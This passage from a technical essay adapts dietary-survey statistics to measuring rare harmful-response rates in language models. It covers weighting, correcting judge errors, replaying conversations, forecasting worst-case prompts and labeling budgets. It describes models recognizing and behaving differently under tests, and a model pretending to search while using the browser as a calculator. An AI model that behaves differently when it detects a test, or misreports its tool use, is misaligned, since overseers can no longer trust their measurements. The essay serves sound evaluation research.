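Both sums run over the sample. The views cancel in $C_j/d_j$, leaving a weight proportional to $1/(a_j+\epsilon)$. With equal views, an item with a risk score of 0.8 is about eight times as likely to be sampled as one with a score of 0.1, and it gets about an eighth of the weight. A poor risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In a simulation, making the score much worse widened the 95% interval by 63% and left the bias below 0.3% of the true value.

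In three policy areas at Pinterest, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8, compared with sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next. Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't check it against another method.

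Oversampling high-scoring items too heavily can make the estimate less precise. In the simulation, with 10,000 labels, sampling by the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Sampling by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling by the score itself, even though violations now made up a fifth of the sample. A few low-scoring items had such large weights that the 10,000 labels were about as informative as 100 equally weighted ones.

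### Weighting the judge's errors

The judge's error rates belong to a population too. If the judge wrongly flags some kinds of harmless content more often than others, the false positive rate that matters is the average over what people actually see:

$$\bar f = \sum_{j \in H} v_j\, f_j.$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmless items, $v_j$ is item $j$'s share of all views of harmless items, and $f_j$ is the chance that the judge flags item $j$ by mistake. Sensitivity needs the same weighting over harmful items.

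In the earlier example with hard and ordinary prompts, suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful responses. It wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses to hard prompts, because they discuss dangerous subjects, and 0.1% of harmless responses to ordinary ones. Its false positive rate is 1.0% on a validation set with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, but 0.10% in traffic. The judge flags 0.13% of responses in traffic. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the true harmful rate of 0.03% when we use the false positive rate weighted to match traffic (0.10%), but about −1% when we use the unweighted rate from the validation set (1.0%).

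Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the validation items from the same probability sample and weighting them the same way. In everyday use they publish the uncorrected figure, but their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example with hard and ordinary prompts, the false positive rate is about four fifths of the flagged rate, so the correction is needed.

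### Replaying real conversations before release

A new model has no traffic to sample before its release, so Williams and colleagues replay conversations that people had with the previous model. They pick a user message at random, keep the conversation up to that point, and have the new model write the next response. A grader model checks that response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are a random sample of past use, every $w_i$ is equal and the plain average estimates the rate of misbehaviour in traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced that the company had started using the method.

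Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for hard prompts. Across 60 combinations of category and model, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, but much of that correlation could come from some categories always being more common than others. A stricter test compares replay with the assumption that rates stay the same from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer to the real rate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and the preregistered test found no overall advantage (p = 0.66). Replay did better where it was most needed: it was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

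The largest error was for a behavior in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute the error more to differences between the test software and the live product than to differences between old and new conversations. When they replayed old and new conversations in the same software, the rates never differed by more than a factor of about 2.5.

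The grader's errors may matter more than these comparisons suggest. A false positive rate of one in 10,000 would add about 10 cases per 100,000 responses, more than the measured rate for self-harm (3.7) or extremism (4.6). The researchers used the same grader for the predictions and the real traffic, so any false flags would appear in both and make the two agree more closely.

The dataset also excludes OpenAI's business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attachments, temporary chats and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning to misuse a model might well prefer a temporary chat.

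Outside researchers have no access to private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions were still accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, at least for OpenAI's models.

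### Forecasting the worst prompt among many

An average is a poor guide to the most dangerous prompt a model will receive. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use a small test to predict the highest failure rate of any single prompt in a much larger set.

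They start by measuring the rate $p_i$ of each test prompt and converting it to an *elicitation score*,

$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i),$$

which spreads out rates close to 0 and 1. They then take the ten highest scores. Among $m$ test prompts, the highest score stands for a level that about one prompt in $m$ exceeds, the second highest for two in $m$, and so on. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$, they fit a straight line to these ten points:

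$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The slope $a$ is negative, since fewer prompts have high scores. To find the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they set $S$ to $1/n$, solve for the score and convert it back to a rate:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale.

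A fitted beta distribution gives a related forecast. When $p$ is close to 1, $-\log p$ is close to $1-p$, and the share of a beta distribution above $p$ is close to $(1-p)^\beta/(\beta B(\alpha,\beta))$. The logarithm of this share is therefore a straight line in $\psi$ with slope $-\beta$. All the prompts determine $\beta$, including thousands that almost never fail, whereas Jones and colleagues use only the ten most dangerous.

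The table compares the two for the earlier beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 4.95$. The line passes through the beta values for one prompt in 100 and one in 1,000. Between these points, $-\log p$ falls from 1.54 to 0.79, so on the line it is multiplied by 0.51 for every further factor of ten. The last column shows the earlier population with only three failure rates.

| One prompt in | Beta distribution | Straight line | Three rates |
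|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 21% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 46% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 67% | 51% |
| 100,000 | 77% | 81% | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | 85% | 90% | 51% |

If the rates follow a beta distribution, the line is only slightly too high. But five responses per prompt can't rule out the three-rate population, where no prompt fails more than 51% of the time. The line doesn't solve this, because it requires accurate rates for the top prompts, and five labels per prompt are too few to estimate those rates accurately.

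Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling by calculating the exact probability that a model would write one specified harmful answer. They did this for 19 dangerous substances, with up to 100,000 prompts each, on Claude models from 2024. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, while a log-normal model fitted to all the test prompts was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so some of the others must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

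A model can cause harm in many ways besides giving one specified answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and searched them for a keyword indicating harm. The forecasts had an average error of 17 percentage points, and in three quarters of cases they correctly predicted whether the highest rate would exceed 50%.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a small test can miss a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none, and the line then describes only the safer prompts. They tested the forecast on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven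 open models. Their remedy is to train the model until its highest scores fall on a line. This cut the squared error on the toxic prompts to about a third, but they caution that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of real risk.

Angell and colleagues predicted the highest rates on new prompts more successfully. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, and the rates measured on 30% of them approximated the worst cases in the rest well. This test was easier because a random split leaves rewordings of most requests in both parts.

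The number $n$ also has to count only prompts of the kind used to fit the line. If a tester fits the line to hard prompts, and one in 500 real prompts is hard, then a million real prompts include about 2,000 hard ones, and the forecast is the line's value at $n = 2{,}000$.

### What "usual" means over time

Dietary researchers choose the period they study as carefully as the people. For a study of intake over a year, the National Cancer Institute recommends spreading the dietary recalls over all days of the week and all seasons. One recall per person is enough to estimate the group's mean intake, as long as different people report on different days.

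Safety tests usually cover a much shorter period. OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.4 come from two weeks in March. OpenAI measured 11.4 hateful responses per 100,000 with GPT-5, then 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0 with the three later models. The models may not explain these changes. Williams and colleagues found that for the typical category, the rate varied more between weeks with the same model than between one model and the next. Changing the model mattered more only for the categories with the largest swings. OpenAI was also updating system prompts during these weeks, so users were not the only cause of the weekly variation.

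Sampling more responses from the same week can't reduce this kind of variation, because a change that affects the whole week affects all of them. Similarly, Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas at Pinterest, shifts in topic and the labeler's decisions on borderline cases account for more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does.

If people start sending a different mix of prompts, the old values of $p_i$ still hold, and the tester only needs new weights to update the estimate. If the developer changes the model or its system prompt, the values of $p_i$ change and the tester has to collect new responses. If people start sending new kinds of prompts, for example after the developer adds a tool, the tester needs both new weights and new responses.

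### When the model recognizes the test

People who keep a food diary often eat less, or choose simpler meals, because they have to write everything down. Nutritionists call this *reactivity*. An unannounced 24-hour recall largely avoids it, since people have already eaten by the time the interviewer asks.

A language model can often recognize a test from the prompt, even though it can't know beforehand that one is coming. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

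Williams and colleagues found a wider gap on OpenAI's own tests. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of test records and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In tests for scheming or cheating, its written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use.

A model that recognizes a test might behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it concludes that a simulation has no real consequences. OpenAI states that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Recognizing a test may also leave behavior unchanged. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the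 same whether or not they say they are being tested. But a model may recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones.

Suppose a model gives harmful responses 1% of the time in real use and 0.5% of the time when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes every test prompt, the measured rate is 0.5%, and the counts alone can't show that this is half the real rate. Collecting more responses and human labels would only bring the estimate closer to 0.5%. Weighting doesn't help either, because it changes how much each prompt counts, not how the model responded to it.

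Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. On all three measures of test recognition that Williams and colleagues used, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic. Agents are harder to test this way, because they read files and call other programs, and a tester can't run an unreleased model on live systems. The researchers had a second language model imitate the programs' replies. At first, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past replies and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

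## How many prompts, repeats and human labels are needed

A tester can spend money on new prompts, on more responses to the same prompts, or on people who check the judge. The best way to divide the budget depends on which quantity the tester wants to estimate, so choosing that quantity comes first.

### The procedure

1. Choose the quantity, the population of prompts and any threshold before collecting data. The usual rate, the share of prompts that fail more than 1% of the time and the chance of a failure in 100 tries need different data.
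2. Draw prompts at random from that population, or record how many real prompts each one stands for.
3. Run a pilot with a few hundred prompts to get rough values of $\mu$ and $\alpha+\beta$. Then choose $n$ and $m$, and send each prompt in a new conversation every time.
4. Label all responses with one fixed version of the judge, including its instructions and any threshold.
5. Have people label some flagged and some unflagged responses, chosen at random and spread over many prompts, without seeing the judge's labels.
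6. Correct the average for the judge's errors. If the distribution matters, fit the beta-binomial with those errors in the likelihood.
7. Calculate intervals by resampling whole prompts.
8. Check the fit.

It is easy to forget to hide the judge's labels in step 5. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, 2026) used language models to search records of AI agents for faults in the tests, such as answers left where the agent could find them. In the final comparison, the human reviewers could see what the models had flagged. This saves time, but it may bias the human labels towards the judge's and make the judge look better than it is.

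Step 7 is a *bootstrap*, which Tooze also suggests for dietary estimates. A computer draws 1,000 prompts at random from a test set of 1,000, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn prompt keeps all its responses and human labels. The tester redoes the correction and the fit on the new set, repeats the whole process 1,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If some prompts are rewordings of one request, the computer should draw the whole group together. Tironi and colleagues needed at most 1.4 seconds on one processor core to fit and compare four beta mixtures, so 1,000 repetitions would take less than half an hour. If no prompt in the test set fails, every new set is also free of failures and the interval has no width, so the tester has to use the rule of three instead.

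For step 8, the tester can count the prompts with zero, one, two or more flags and compare these counts to the statistical model's predictions. A bad match is a reason to reject the model, but very different distributions can predict the same counts, so a good match is only weak support. A more informative check is to sample a few dozen prompts hundreds of times each and compare the results to the model's predictions for those prompts.

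### New prompts or more repeats

With an accurate judge, the variance of the estimated usual rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{nm}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. If it were zero, only the total number of responses, $nm$, would matter. In the running example, with a usual rate of 1% and $\alpha+\beta = 5$, $\rho$ is one sixth. With five responses per prompt, the bracket is 1.67, so the 5,000 responses give only as much precision as 3,000 independent ones.

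The standard error of the average is 0.18 percentage points with 1,000 prompts tried five times each, and 0.14 points with 5,000 prompts tried once each. A response to a new prompt always reduces this error more than another response to a prompt already tried.

New prompts may cost more, though, especially if experts write them. If a new prompt costs $c$ times as much as one judged response, the number of repeats that gives the smallest standard error for a given budget is

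$$m = \sqrt{c\,(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

When $\alpha+\beta = 5$ and a prompt costs 20 times as much as a response, the best choice is ten responses per prompt. If a prompt and a response cost the same, the best choice is about two.

All this assumes that the test prompts are a sample from a larger population. If the tester only wants the average rate on these 1,000 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no error, and the standard error with five responses per prompt falls from 0.18 to 0.13 points. Testers who publish an interval should therefore state whether it covers the rate for the larger population or only for the test prompts.

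In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated the average of 4,400 recorded outcomes, five for each of a fixed set of 880 programming tasks. One output per task can estimate this average well, and exactly if the five outcomes for each task always agree. But a single output per task can't show whether they agree, so a valid interval has to stay wide.

With 1,100 outputs, the researchers took one output from each of the 880 tasks and a second from 220 tasks chosen at random. They used the number of disagreements within these pairs to narrow the interval. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the interval was narrower on average than one from 1,100 outputs drawn at random from all 4,400, with a median reduction of 30.6%. With only 15 repeats, the median reduction was about 3%. Repeating 440 or all 880 tasks narrowed the interval by about a third, but required more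 outputs.

The same kind of interval was narrower in only 6 of 144 comparisons on agent tasks where a run could include two attempts. Cheng and colleagues did not test rare harmful responses.

The distribution of prompt-level rates, unlike the average, cannot be estimated without repeats.

### The rule of 50 to 100

Tooze's 50 to 100 people who ate the food on both recalled days correspond, in a safety test, to 50 to 100 prompts with at least two failures. In the running example, a prompt tried twice fails both times with probability 0.00175, so getting 50 such prompts would require a test with 28,600 prompts. The table gives what is needed to reach 50 with different numbers of repeats.

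| Responses per prompt | Prompts needed | Total responses | Standard error of the usual rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28,600 | 57,000 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 5,100 | 25,000 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 2,200 | 22,000 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 23,000 | 0.13 |

Reaching 100 would take twice as many prompts and responses. Going from two to five responses per prompt cuts the total number of responses by more than half. Beyond five, more repeats reduce the number of prompts but hardly change the total number of responses, and they make the estimate of the usual rate less precise. If the usual rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, with the same $\alpha+\beta$, the test would need about ten times as many prompts.

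The rule comes from dietary assessment, and nobody appears to have tested it on AI outputs. It was meant to measure how much one person's portions vary, and yes-or-no labels have no equivalent of portion size. Counting the prompts that fail twice is still useful. With two responses per prompt, the share of prompts that fail both times estimates $E[p^2]$, which together with the mean gives the spread in failure rates between prompts. The standard error of this estimate is about 14% of its value with 50 such prompts and about 10% with 100.

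Increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 5,100, with five responses to each, would reduce the standard error for the share of prompts above a 1% failure rate from 2.5 percentage points to 1.1. If the beta shape is right, an estimate of 12.2% would then have an interval from about 10% to 14%, instead of 7% to 17%.

Studies of repeated sampling offer some guidance on $m$. Tironi and colleagues measured how many trials per task were needed for predictions over 60 attempts to come within 3 points of the 80-trial result. The median was 15 trials for the beta model and 35 for the naive estimate. The tasks were mostly mathematics problems, not tests for rare harms.

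*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimated failure rates on safety prompts settled after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt, and suggests that testers could stop there. This could mislead them about rare failures, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 50 responses, and its estimated failure rate would then look stable at zero. The stopping rule is safer for prompts that fail often.

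### Planning the human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. For $N$ judged responses, with $V_0$ harmless and $V_1$ harmful responses that people have labeled, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + (1-\mu)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{V_0} + \mu^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{V_1}\right].$$

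The earlier judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If it is validated on 500 random responses, of which five are harmful, the main test contributes a standard error of 0.22 percentage points to the estimated harm rate. Estimating the false positive rate contributes 0.50 points, and estimating the sensitivity contributes 0.15. Judging more responses would therefore help little, because most of the error comes from the limited number of labels on harmless responses.

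Reducing the standard error of $f$ to 0.1 percentage points takes $0.01 \times 0.99 / 0.001^2$, or about 9,900 labeled harmless responses. The whole test contains only 5,000 responses, so it would be cheaper to have people label all of them and not use the judge.

Lee and colleagues also propose using a small pilot to decide how to divide a labeling budget between harmful and harmless responses. This helps little when failures are rare. In the example, the best division is about 33 harmless responses for every harmful one, instead of the 99 in a random sample, but it reduces the labels' share of the variance by only about 4%. It is also hard to carry out, because nobody knows which responses are harmful until people have read them. Before then, a tester can choose responses only by the judge's label.

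### Checking every flag and a sample of the rest

Using the judge's label to choose which responses people check works much better. The judge flags about 95 of the 5,000 responses, and 45 of those flags are right. If people check all 95, they remove the false flags, and the tester no longer needs to estimate $f$. The remaining error comes from about five harmful responses among the 4,905 that the judge passed.

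To estimate that number, people audit a random sample of the passed responses. If they audit 500, each one represents 9.8 passed responses, so each harmful response they find counts as 9.8 and adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimated rate.

| Passed responses audited | Total human labels | Chance of finding no missed harm | Standard error from the audit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 195 | 90% | 0.31 |
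| 500 | 595 | 58% | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1,095 | 32% | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 2,095 | 7% | 0.05 |

With 595 labels, the overall standard error is 0.19 points if all responses are independent, or 0.22 points with five responses per prompt. The variance formulas of Chen and colleagues gave a standard error of 0.35 points for the best use of 500 randomly chosen labels, also with independent responses. Most of the improvement comes from the first 95 labels.

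Missed harms take the most human labels to estimate because they are rare. People find harm in about one in two of the responses the judge flagged, but in only one in 980 of those it passed. An audit of 500 passed responses therefore typically finds no harmful responses or one, and neither result narrows the estimate much. If it finds one, the 95% interval for the number of missed harms runs from one to about 54. Adding the 45 confirmed flags gives a harm rate in this test of between 0.9% and 2.0%, even before allowing for the choice of prompts. If the audit finds none, the rule of three still allows up to about 29 missed harms.

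Mohl and colleagues calculated that a usable estimate of sensitivity needs about 100 confirmed positives. Finding that many would mean reading around 1,000 records if 10% contained a fault, or 10,000 if 1% did. They sampled flagged and unflagged records separately, aiming for 25 of each per benchmark, and weighted the results to match the original proportions, but they still struggled to find 100 positives. For one type of fault, reviewers checked 167 of 895 records, and one model's estimated sensitivity was 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

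An audit can find more missed harms if it oversamples suspicious responses, such as those the judge passed with low confidence. The weighting is the same as for sampling real traffic. Dobi and colleagues advise trying different settings in a pilot and using the mildest oversampling that yields enough positives. Oversampling this way works only if the judge's confidence is related to its mistakes. A harmful response that the judge passes with high confidence has a small chance of selection and a large weight, so a single one in the sample can dominate the estimate. At Pinterest, experts review such influential items again when an estimate moves unexpectedly.

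Testers who expect to find no failures can use the rule of three to plan their sample size. To rule out a failure rate of $\mu$ when the judge catches a share $s$ of failures, they need about $3/(s\mu)$ independent responses with no failures detected. Mohl and colleagues used figures that follow this rule, with 75 records to exclude a 5% fault rate if reviewers catch 80% of faults and 120 if a model catches half. Excluding a harmful-response rate of 0.1% with a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses would take about 3,300 responses.

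Checking the flags also simplifies the prompt-level model, because the tester can count only confirmed failures on each prompt and set $f$ to zero in the likelihood. That leaves $s$ as the only error rate. The audit gives a rough value for $s$, so the tester should repeat the fit with a lower and a higher value.

### An experiment that would test the whole procedure

The 365-day simulation of the NCI method used artificial data that fit the method's assumptions. A similar test for AI models could use real prompts and check whether they fit those assumptions.

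A suitable experiment would draw 1,000 prompts from a stated population and sample 2,000 responses to each. For a prompt with a 1% failure rate, 2,000 responses give a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, which is small enough to treat the measured rate as the true one for most purposes. A researcher would then pick five responses per prompt at random, fit the statistical model to them, and compare its predictions with the other 1,995. Repeating this 300 times, as in Tooze's simulation, would show whether the estimates are right on average and how far off a single test can be. Each repetition should also use a different random subset of the prompts, so that the results include the variation due to which prompts are chosen.

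The comparison should cover the usual rate, the share of prompts with rates above 1% and above 10%, and the chance of at least one failure in 100 and in 1,000 tries. The researcher should fix these targets in advance and include the naive estimate as a baseline. Counting how many of the 95% intervals contain the true value would also be useful. If the beta-binomial is no more accurate than the naive estimate for the share of prompts with rates above 1%, the main reason for borrowing the dietary method no longer applies.

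Two million responses are expensive to generate and too many to label by hand. A judge's labels can't serve as the truth, because its false flags would count as failures. The experiment therefore works best with a harm that a program can verify, such as an agent deleting a file it was told to keep, so that every response has a true label. The researcher also runs an ordinary judge on the same responses, fits the sampling model using only the judge's labels and a few hundred true ones, and checks whether the corrected estimates match the rates calculated from all the true labels. This would test the sampling model and the judge correction together.

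An easier first step could be to fit the beta-binomial to five responses per request from the records of Feng and colleagues or Angell and colleagues, who collected 10,000 responses per harmful request. This would need no new data if the researchers share theirs, but it would test only the sampling model, on a few hundred requests. The closest published test, by Tironi and colleagues, used reasoning problems and only 80 trials per task.

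### What to publish with a corrected rate

Readers should be able to redo the correction. They need the flagged rate, the corrected rate, and the number of responses with each combination of judge and human labels. They also need to know how the tester chose the responses that people labeled, so that they can weight them correctly. For the two-stage check, the tester could report that the judge flagged 95 of 5,000 responses, people confirmed 45 of those, and an audit of 500 of the other 4,905 found one more harmful response. The corrected rate is then $(45 + 9.8)/5{,}000$, or 1.1%. If the audit had found none, the tester should report an upper bound on missed harms instead of treating them as zero.

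The counts of prompts with zero, one, two and so on up to $m$ confirmed failures are just as useful and take up almost no space. With five responses per prompt, there are six counts, and anyone can fit their own distribution to them. Anthropic's test of malicious prompts, with ten runs each, would have had 11.

The report should also describe the population of prompts, the model's settings and safeguards, the dates, the version of the judge, who labeled the responses, and how often the labelers disagreed. It should explain what the interval covers. An interval from resampling prompts accounts for chance in the responses and the choice of prompts, and for the judge's errors if each resample repeats the correction. It does not account for human labeling mistakes or for a model that behaves differently because it recognizes the test.

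Any figure other than the average should come with a second estimate from a different distribution that fits the counts about as well. In the running example, the tester would report that the share of prompts with a failure rate above 1% is 12.2% under the beta distribution and 4.0% under the three-rate distribution. Dobi and colleagues' internal dashboards show each estimate with the share of positives in the sample and the number of equally weighted labels that would be as informative as the weighted ones. A tester who oversamples suspicious responses should report these two numbers as well.
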